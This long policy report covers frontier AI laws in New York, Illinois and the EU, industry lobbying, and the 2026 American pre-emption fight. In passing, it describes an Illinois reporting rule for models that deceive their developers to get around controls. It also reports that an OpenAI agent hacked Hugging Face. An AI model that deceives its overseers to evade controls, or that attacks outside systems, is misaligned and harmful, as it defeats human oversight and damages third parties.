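New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

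Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's amended act shares a template with California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's bill also lost an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The negotiations were largely private, so the public record does not show which companies asked for which changes. Because Hochul could have vetoed the whole bill, anyone with access to her office had a last chance to weaken it after both chambers had voted. The AI industry later funded a campaign against Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, when he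 ran for Congress.

### The return of audits in Illinois

Illinois restored annual audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards for AI safety audits existed.

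The table compares the four measures, using the final text of SB 1047 and the amended RAISE Act. Some of the details of the New York law come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
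| **Testing** | Required before release; no release if risk is unreasonable | Developer sets its own tests and publishes a summary | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
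| **Liability** | State could also sue for damages | No new right for victims to sue | No new right for victims to sue | No new right for victims to sue |

WTTW News reports that New York still requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. But the law firm Latham & Watkins finds nothing comparable to the Illinois requirement in California or New York.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. The developer must also publish the audit report, with sensitive material removed.

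The Illinois audits are narrower than those in SB 1047, under which auditors would have examined whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Illinois auditors mainly check whether the developer has published a framework on the required subjects and followed it. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. But an audit could catch a company that promises a test and skips it, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover.

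The Illinois law also counts fewer events as incidents than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while Illinois requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Illinois does require a report before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the state will still not learn of many other near misses.

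Audits may have returned in Illinois for several reasons. Representative Daniel Didech, SB 315's House sponsor, had included them in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Two leading developers supported SB 315, so TechNet could not claim to speak for the whole industry. Developers could also expect an audit of their own commitments to cost much less than a ban on release. It is harder to explain why New York's negotiators removed audits only months before Illinois adopted them almost unanimously.

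Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, but only about 20 percent of the population. Developers are unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state, so the strictest state can influence what they do everywhere.

### The fight over liability for catastrophes

OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed in Illinois earlier in the year. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model helped cause 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol before release. The bill would not have protected developers that caused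 the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Courts usually hold companies liable for carelessness as well as recklessness. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1 percent to half a percent. The safeguard would prevent $10 million in expected damage, so a court might well find the developer careless for leaving it out. Under SB 3444, a developer that had followed its published protocol could have left it out and owed nothing, unless the victims proved recklessness. Oddly, the same developer could have been liable for a disaster that killed 99 people but not for one that killed 100.

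*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. The bill's conditions would have given developers a reason to publish safety plans and follow them. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, considered this a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

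SB 315 includes neither company's preferred liability rule. It gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights unchanged. OpenAI endorsed it anyway and called it one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

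Critics of these laws often cite a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers also gained from these bans, because they could sell alcohol while the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere but thinks the resulting rules will still favour established companies. According to a study it cites, AI may be prone to regulatory capture because the public fears the technology and companies know much more about it than regulators do. R Street would rather leave AI governance to insurers, standards bodies and other private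 organisations.

The companies could benefit from what economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10 percent for one with $50 million. If the rule drove the smaller company out of business and the larger one made $20 million in profit from the smaller one's customers, the larger company would come out $15 million ahead.

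The laws that passed make this strategy difficult. In Illinois, a company that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the act. A company that has trained one but earns less than $500 million a year does not need to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. The fines of up to $3 million apply only to larger developers. Once a growing company crosses the revenue threshold, $5 million would be at most 1 percent of its revenue, though it might still dislike crossing it.

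SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so a well-funded start-up that spent $100 million on training would have faced the same duties as Google. The Chamber of Progress argued in 2024 that the bill favoured models built on established companies' models and would discourage new models. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to SB 1047, and the trade associations that represent many large technology companies opposed both California bills. If large developers had mainly wanted to burden smaller rivals, SB 1047 should have appealed to them more than the later laws.

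OpenAI's position is easier to explain by what each bill would have required of it. It opposed SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, and supported SB 315, which relied mainly on plans OpenAI would write itself. It also had reason to want state laws to be similar. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois committee in April 2026 that the company wanted federal rules but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in aligning their laws. R Street itself suggests that companies may support moderate rules to prevent harsher ones later.

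Large developers could still use these laws against one another. The groups behind SB 53 argued that it required little of large companies beyond what they were already doing voluntarily. A developer that already publishes detailed safety plans would have to do little more, while a competitor that doesn't would have to start publishing them. Anthropic could gain from such a rule and also sincerely believe in it. A company that wants to test its models thoroughly has a legitimate reason to want its competitors to do the same, because it may otherwise lose customers to those that test less.

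The liability bill fits Stigler's idea of industry seeking favours from the state better than any of the safety laws do. It would have protected every frontier developer from some of the largest claims it could face, at the expense of the victims. Some opponents of regulation mainly recommend letting courts handle new harms under long-standing law, and the bill would have weakened that alternative too, because it works only if victims can sue. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that courts can usually handle such harms and warns that new technology laws tend to entrench large companies.

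### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A safety rule can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts that AI for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer invests in safety first, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies share.

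Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 million, which they split equally. The developer contributes *a* units at a cost of *a*² million dollars, and the specialist contributes *b* units at a cost of *b*² million. Their profits, in millions of dollars, are

developer: 2(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

specialist: 2(*a* + *b*) − *b*².

Without a rule, each company does best by contributing one unit, so the finished product has a safety level of 2. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. Although the product already exceeds that level, the developer can now contribute nothing and let the specialist do all the work. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a small profit.

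| Rule | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3 million | $3 million |
| Specialist must deliver at least 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | $3.6 million | $0.36 million |
| Developer must contribute at least 1.2 and specialist must deliver at least 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | $3.36 million | $3.36 million |

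The weak rule lowers safety and moves profit from the specialist to the developer. The stronger pair of rules raises safety and makes both companies better off by committing both to invest more. Without rules, each invests too little because it pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the extra revenue.

On this account, a large developer might welcome rules on the businesses that use its models and resist rules on itself. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how a system was used could lead to the same arrangement if legislators responded by regulating only the businesses that deploy AI. All four state measures avoid this problem because they place their main duties on developers. In a numerical example by Laufer and colleagues, regulating the developer alone raised safety slightly in all three markets they considered.

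The model fits ordinary product safety better than catastrophes. A hospital may pay more for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for a lower chance that someone elsewhere uses the same system to make a weapon. If customers paid nothing for that protection and developers had no other reason to provide it, there would be no voluntary spending for a weak rule to reduce. But developers do spend money on preventing catastrophes, partly to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. A law that let them treat a published plan as sufficient, or shielded them from lawsuits, could reduce that spending even if it applied directly to them.

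## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Like the American state laws, it places duties directly on frontier developers, but its maximum fines are far higher. The EU's treaties also require the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consult unions and employers before it proposes one on working conditions. Election spending matters less than in the United States, because commissioners do not run for office and members of the European Parliament stand on party lists, often under national limits on donations or spending. If AI companies' influence depended mainly on weak unions and campaign money, they should have had less success in Brussels.

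### What developers must do

The Act contains two sets of rules that news reports often confuse. The high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and include the Act's main rules on workplace AI. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and apply to developers regardless of how their customers use the models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Catastrophic-safety rules also apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and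 protect the models from theft.

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the threshold. Twice as many parameters would put it well above. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk.

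Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million, while the New York and Illinois laws cap fines at $3 million.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no duties specific to general-purpose models. Legislators began to consider adding them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, follows the dispute over these duties through internal documents and records of meetings.

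In March 2023, the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings on AI with outside groups that month, the most of any month that year. The Parliament then dropped the idea, and its June position instead required developers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the involvement of independent experts. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to the lobbying. But the first proposal would also have made many harmless activities high-risk, as the conservative MEP Axel Voss pointed out.

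Microsoft told the Commission that the law should address the risks of applications rather than the technology, which would have moved most duties from developers to their customers. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. By October, Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models, but it had also asked negotiators to remove the references to independent experts. Google wanted negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models.

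The most effective opposition came from European governments. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks but had only about 18 employees. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral from its founding, wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped organise a protest letter from 150 European companies. Germany had its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, which had just raised $500 million. In November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The three governments then proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

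This was a serious threat because France, Germany and Italy needed only one more country to block the law. EU laws of this kind need the support of governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and four countries with more than 35 percent can block one. The three countries have about 47 percent between them.

Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises the start-ups' American connections. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major investor. But Mistral also had its own reasons to object, and France listened for reasons that had little to do with Google. Olson's theory does not easily explain how a company with 18 employees gained such influence. Mistral had little money for lobbying and few jobs it could threaten to cut, but the French government wanted a national champion and so had a stake in its success.

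### The December 2023 compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December after a session of about 36 hours. All general-purpose models would face basic duties, and only those with systemic risk would face heavier ones. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 probably exceeded the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, while Mistral's published models were far below it. The threshold therefore spared the European start-ups the heavier duties, at least for a while, without exempting the largest American companies.

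Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the deal severely weakened most of the binding obligations and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. The Act did lose the involvement of independent experts, and it limited mandatory risk assessment to the most capable models. But a developer that does not sign the code must still obey the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

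### Drafting the code of practice

The code matters because the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify which risks to consider or how to test for them. The Commission appointed 13 experts to fill in these details, starting in September 2024. According to Euronews (2025), about 1,000 participants could comment through meetings and workshops.

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl interviewed participants and obtained companies' lobbying papers. They report that the Commission approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting, but held separate workshops for model developers with the experts who chaired it. About half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. The other 350 or so organisations could submit written questions at crowded meetings and vote on which ones should be answered, but could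 not unmute themselves. They did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The experts had good reason to consult developers, who know more than anyone else about how to test their models, but less reason where nobody else could check what the companies told them. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers.

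The consultants who organised the process also had ties to the industry. One had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to a firm that works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaign groups planned a complaint to the EU's ombudsman. A public-management professor the groups consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants handled meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read.

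The second draft divided risks into systemic risks, which developers had to address, and additional risks, which they only had to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the additional risks, and the third draft moved it. The third draft also weakened the copyright chapter. The second draft had required developers to check the copyright status of data they got from others, but the third asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

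The identical wording is the best evidence that companies changed the text. But the experts may have had their own reasons for the change, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate.

The risks of weapons and loss of human control stayed on the mandatory list. One participant from an AI governance non-profit said companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright claims threatened developers with large, immediate costs. Testing requirements cost them less because most leading developers already ran some tests for dangerous capabilities.

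Pressure on the Commission continued until the end of the drafting process. In April 2025, the US government sent it a letter opposing the code. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final stage of drafting.

The final code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires their developers to examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also restores some of the independent scrutiny that the Act had dropped. Developers must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they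 cannot find a suitable evaluator.

The largest signatories of the code of practice include Amazon, Google and Microsoft (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*). OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose home governments had fought binding rules less than two years earlier. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it and said the code went beyond the Act. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) acknowledges the disputes over access but argues that the code could help other governments regulate the most capable models.

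### What the digital omnibus delayed

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026. The table shows how it affects each of the two sets of rules, using dates from National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

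| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

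*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with the industry's requests. DigitalEurope, a trade association, had asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the technical standards for complying with them were ready. The Commission proposed a delay of almost a year and a half. It attributed the delay to unfinished standards and guidelines, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. These were late, so the match between request and proposal is weak evidence that lobbying caused the delay.

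A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed category, but it must then register the system in a public database. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration, and the Commission proposed to drop it for these systems. Missing standards do not explain that proposal. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) reports that the Parliament and the governments restored the duty. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias.

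Meta had asked for a pause on the whole Act, but the EU did not pause the model rules. The omnibus even gave the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces those rules, sole authority over certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, and powers to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties.

The EU's AI Office is small for the task of overseeing frontier models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to these models. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

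Critics of the omnibus disagree about its importance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will eventually face most of the same high-risk duties. Civil society groups called the Commission's package, which also included a separate proposal to loosen data-protection law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

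### Budgets and meetings

Technology companies' declared annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, which also reports an estimated 890 full-time technology lobbyists. That is about 25 lobbyists for each member of the AI Office's evaluation unit, though the lobbyists work on all kinds of digital policy.

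LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73 million because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. The table compares some of its figures with figures for three European trade union organisations from LobbyFacts' *European Trade Union Confederation* (2025), *European Transport Workers' Federation* and *industriAll European Trade Union*.

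| Organisation | Declared annual lobbying spending | Register data |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | May 2026 |
| Amazon | €9 million | May 2026 |
| Apple | €8 million | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | May 2026 |
| BusinessEurope (employers) | €6 million or more | May 2026 |
| European Transport Workers' Federation | €3.0–3.5 million | 2023 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | €1.0–1.25 million | 2023 |
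| industriAll Europe (manufacturing, mining and energy unions) | €0.8–0.9 million | 2022 |

Business also gets most of the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society. MEPs reported 277 meetings on AI by mid-October that year, 185 of them with industry and about one in ten with civil society. For the omnibus, the Commission held five workshops to check how digital rules worked in practice. Of the 138 participants, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

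These figures come from the EU's transparency register and from officials' own reports, and both have gaps. Registration is voluntary, although lobbyists need it for many meetings. Organisations declare spending in broad bands and for all subjects together, so the register doesn't show how much Meta spent on the AI Act. Since 2021, non-commercial groups have declared their whole budgets instead of their lobbying costs, so their figures can't be compared fairly with companies' figures. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) notes that MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

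LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory believe that companies underreport their lobbying spending. When the register's staff investigated the groups' complaint in 2025, the corrections added €2.5 million to declared spending and removed about €45 million, apparently because some organisations had declared far too much. The groups excluded 16 implausibly high entries from their 2026 list.

### What the unions asked for

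The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents 45 million workers and has a declared lobbying budget of between two and three cents per worker. It still had 272 recorded high-level meetings with the Commission by January 2025. BusinessEurope, with a budget about five times as large, had about 600 by 2026. The ETUC had access to the Commission, but used it mainly for issues other than the rules for general-purpose AI models.

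In December 2022, ETUC (2022) called the proposed Act "not suitable" for regulating AI in the workplace. The proposal let companies that sell hiring and monitoring software certify their own products, and gave workers' representatives no right to information or consultation. The ETUC wanted a separate directive requiring employers to assess an AI system's effects together with unions before using it. The directive would also ban fully automated decisions on matters such as dismissals, and let workers challenge decisions that software had influenced.

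ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025) repeated this demand and added others on copyright, data workers' conditions, energy use, monopolies and public investment. It also condemned the Commission's decision to withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. None of its demands concerned weapons, loss of control or other catastrophic risks. ETUC (2025) wrote to MEPs that October about "high risks", by which it meant risks at work.

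The rules on consultation partly explain this. The AI Act is based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so the Commission did not have to consult unions as it does on working conditions. A directive on AI at work would give unions a guaranteed role. The first round of consultation on the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act, which may include such rules, drew 12 union organisations and 22 employers' organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push*. The responsible commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. Governments and the Parliament would then have to agree to it.

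### How much lobbying changed the rules

Campaign groups compare the final rules with the strongest drafts, such as the Parliament's 2023 position or the second draft of the code, and conclude that industry weakened them. Compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, however, the rules became stricter, because developers started with no specific duties and ended with binding ones backed by large fines. Both comparisons are accurate, but both baselines have problems. Legislators often ask for more than they expect to get, so the strongest drafts may overstate what the law would have contained without lobbying. The 2021 proposal is a poor baseline because ChatGPT later drew voters' attention to general-purpose AI.

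Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records that Apple, DigitalEurope and several others rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims about them, while Google and Meta did not respond.

Lobbying had more effect on how many models and risks the rules covered than on whether developers would face binding rules. Industry probably helped to narrow the Act's risk assessments, remove discrimination from the code's mandatory list of risks and soften the code's copyright rules. But when France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding duties altogether, the Parliament's negotiators refused, supported by public concern about ChatGPT. The experts who drafted the code kept the most serious dangers in it and restored some outside evaluation.

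The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules and left the model rules alone, which is not what Olson would expect, since a handful of wealthy developers should resist more effectively than thousands of scattered employers. A possible reason is that employers, banks and manufacturers in every member country have to comply with the high-risk rules, and their national associations already lobby their own governments. The model rules' heaviest duties fall mostly on American companies, which employ few voters in most of Europe. Governments fought hardest against those duties in 2023, when they thought Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have to comply with them.

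## Federal pre-emption and AI money in the 2026 American elections

A company that dislikes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois can fight them state by state, or it can ask Congress to override them all at once, which is called pre-emption. Much of the AI industry has wanted pre-emption since 2025. Its supporters sought it from Congress, then from the White House, and then spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. A rival network that also had industry money spent about as much against them. By early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden the state laws nor passed a catastrophic-safety rule of its own.

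### From a moratorium to an executive order

The first attempt at federal pre-emption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters put it in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which Congress does not typically do, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Congress is more likely to pre-empt state laws when an industry fears the growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and will accept a federal rule in exchange for pre-emption. In July 2025, no governor had yet signed a frontier AI law, so developers had little reason to accept a federal rule.

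Supporters next tried and failed to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Because the defence bill was outside the budget process, they needed 60 votes in the Senate, and LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that this meant winning over seven Democrats.

On December 11, 2025, Donald Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order targeting state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some federal broadband funds to the states on the list. It also asked two advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and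 the states' own use of AI.

Some states changed course before any court had ruled. xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring. In May 2026, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

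In February, the White House wrote to the Utah state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

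### A federal bill with rules of its own

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support pre-emption. According to LawAI, he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had motivated her.

The first draft of the Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its proposals for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, independent verification and a three-year limit on state rules. A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society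 and labour opposed it. So did 203 state legislators from 42 states.

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that go well beyond the state laws:

- Large developers would need an annual outside audit of whether they follow their safety frameworks.
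- The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate.
- The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days.
- Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, ten times the maximum in Illinois.

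In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. The bill would therefore override state catastrophic-risk rules but leave most workplace AI rules in place.

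After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a floor. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24. This would remove most of what pre-emption offered the industry, and Obernolte had not agreed to it by December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A floor could also cause disputes over which law is stricter, for example if a state required faster incident reports but allowed weaker audits.

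The White House, many technology companies and their trade associations favour a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption. Privacy and consumer groups, state legislators from both parties, AI safety groups and Anthropic are on the other side. The two sides have moved closer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which the association's president said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and Fiefia was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

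The state laws have survived partly because their opponents had to pass a federal bill to pre-empt them. The obstacles to passing that bill also stood in the way of a federal safety rule.

### What the two networks spent

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favour light regulation under a single federal law. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave the network $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Public First, which formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future, supports stricter rules and opposes federal pre-emption.

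According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections. Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Several earlier reports gave very different totals, mainly because they covered other dates or groups. They include Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*; Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*; Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*; Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026); and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

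| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future's spending up to mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |
| $48 million | Spending by all AI safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October | Curi |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries only | Sledge |
| Over $180 million | Donations from the AI industry to both sides, spent or not | Campaign Legal Center |
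| $250 million | Spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries | White |

Leading the Future would have had to spend $25.6 million in the last three weeks of the campaign to bring its total from $28.4 million to $54 million. It had a little over $20 million left in mid-October and had reported no new donations for the previous quarter. It may have spent nearly all its cash and raised more, or the higher figure may include costs that the lower one left out, such as advertising by its nonprofit arm.

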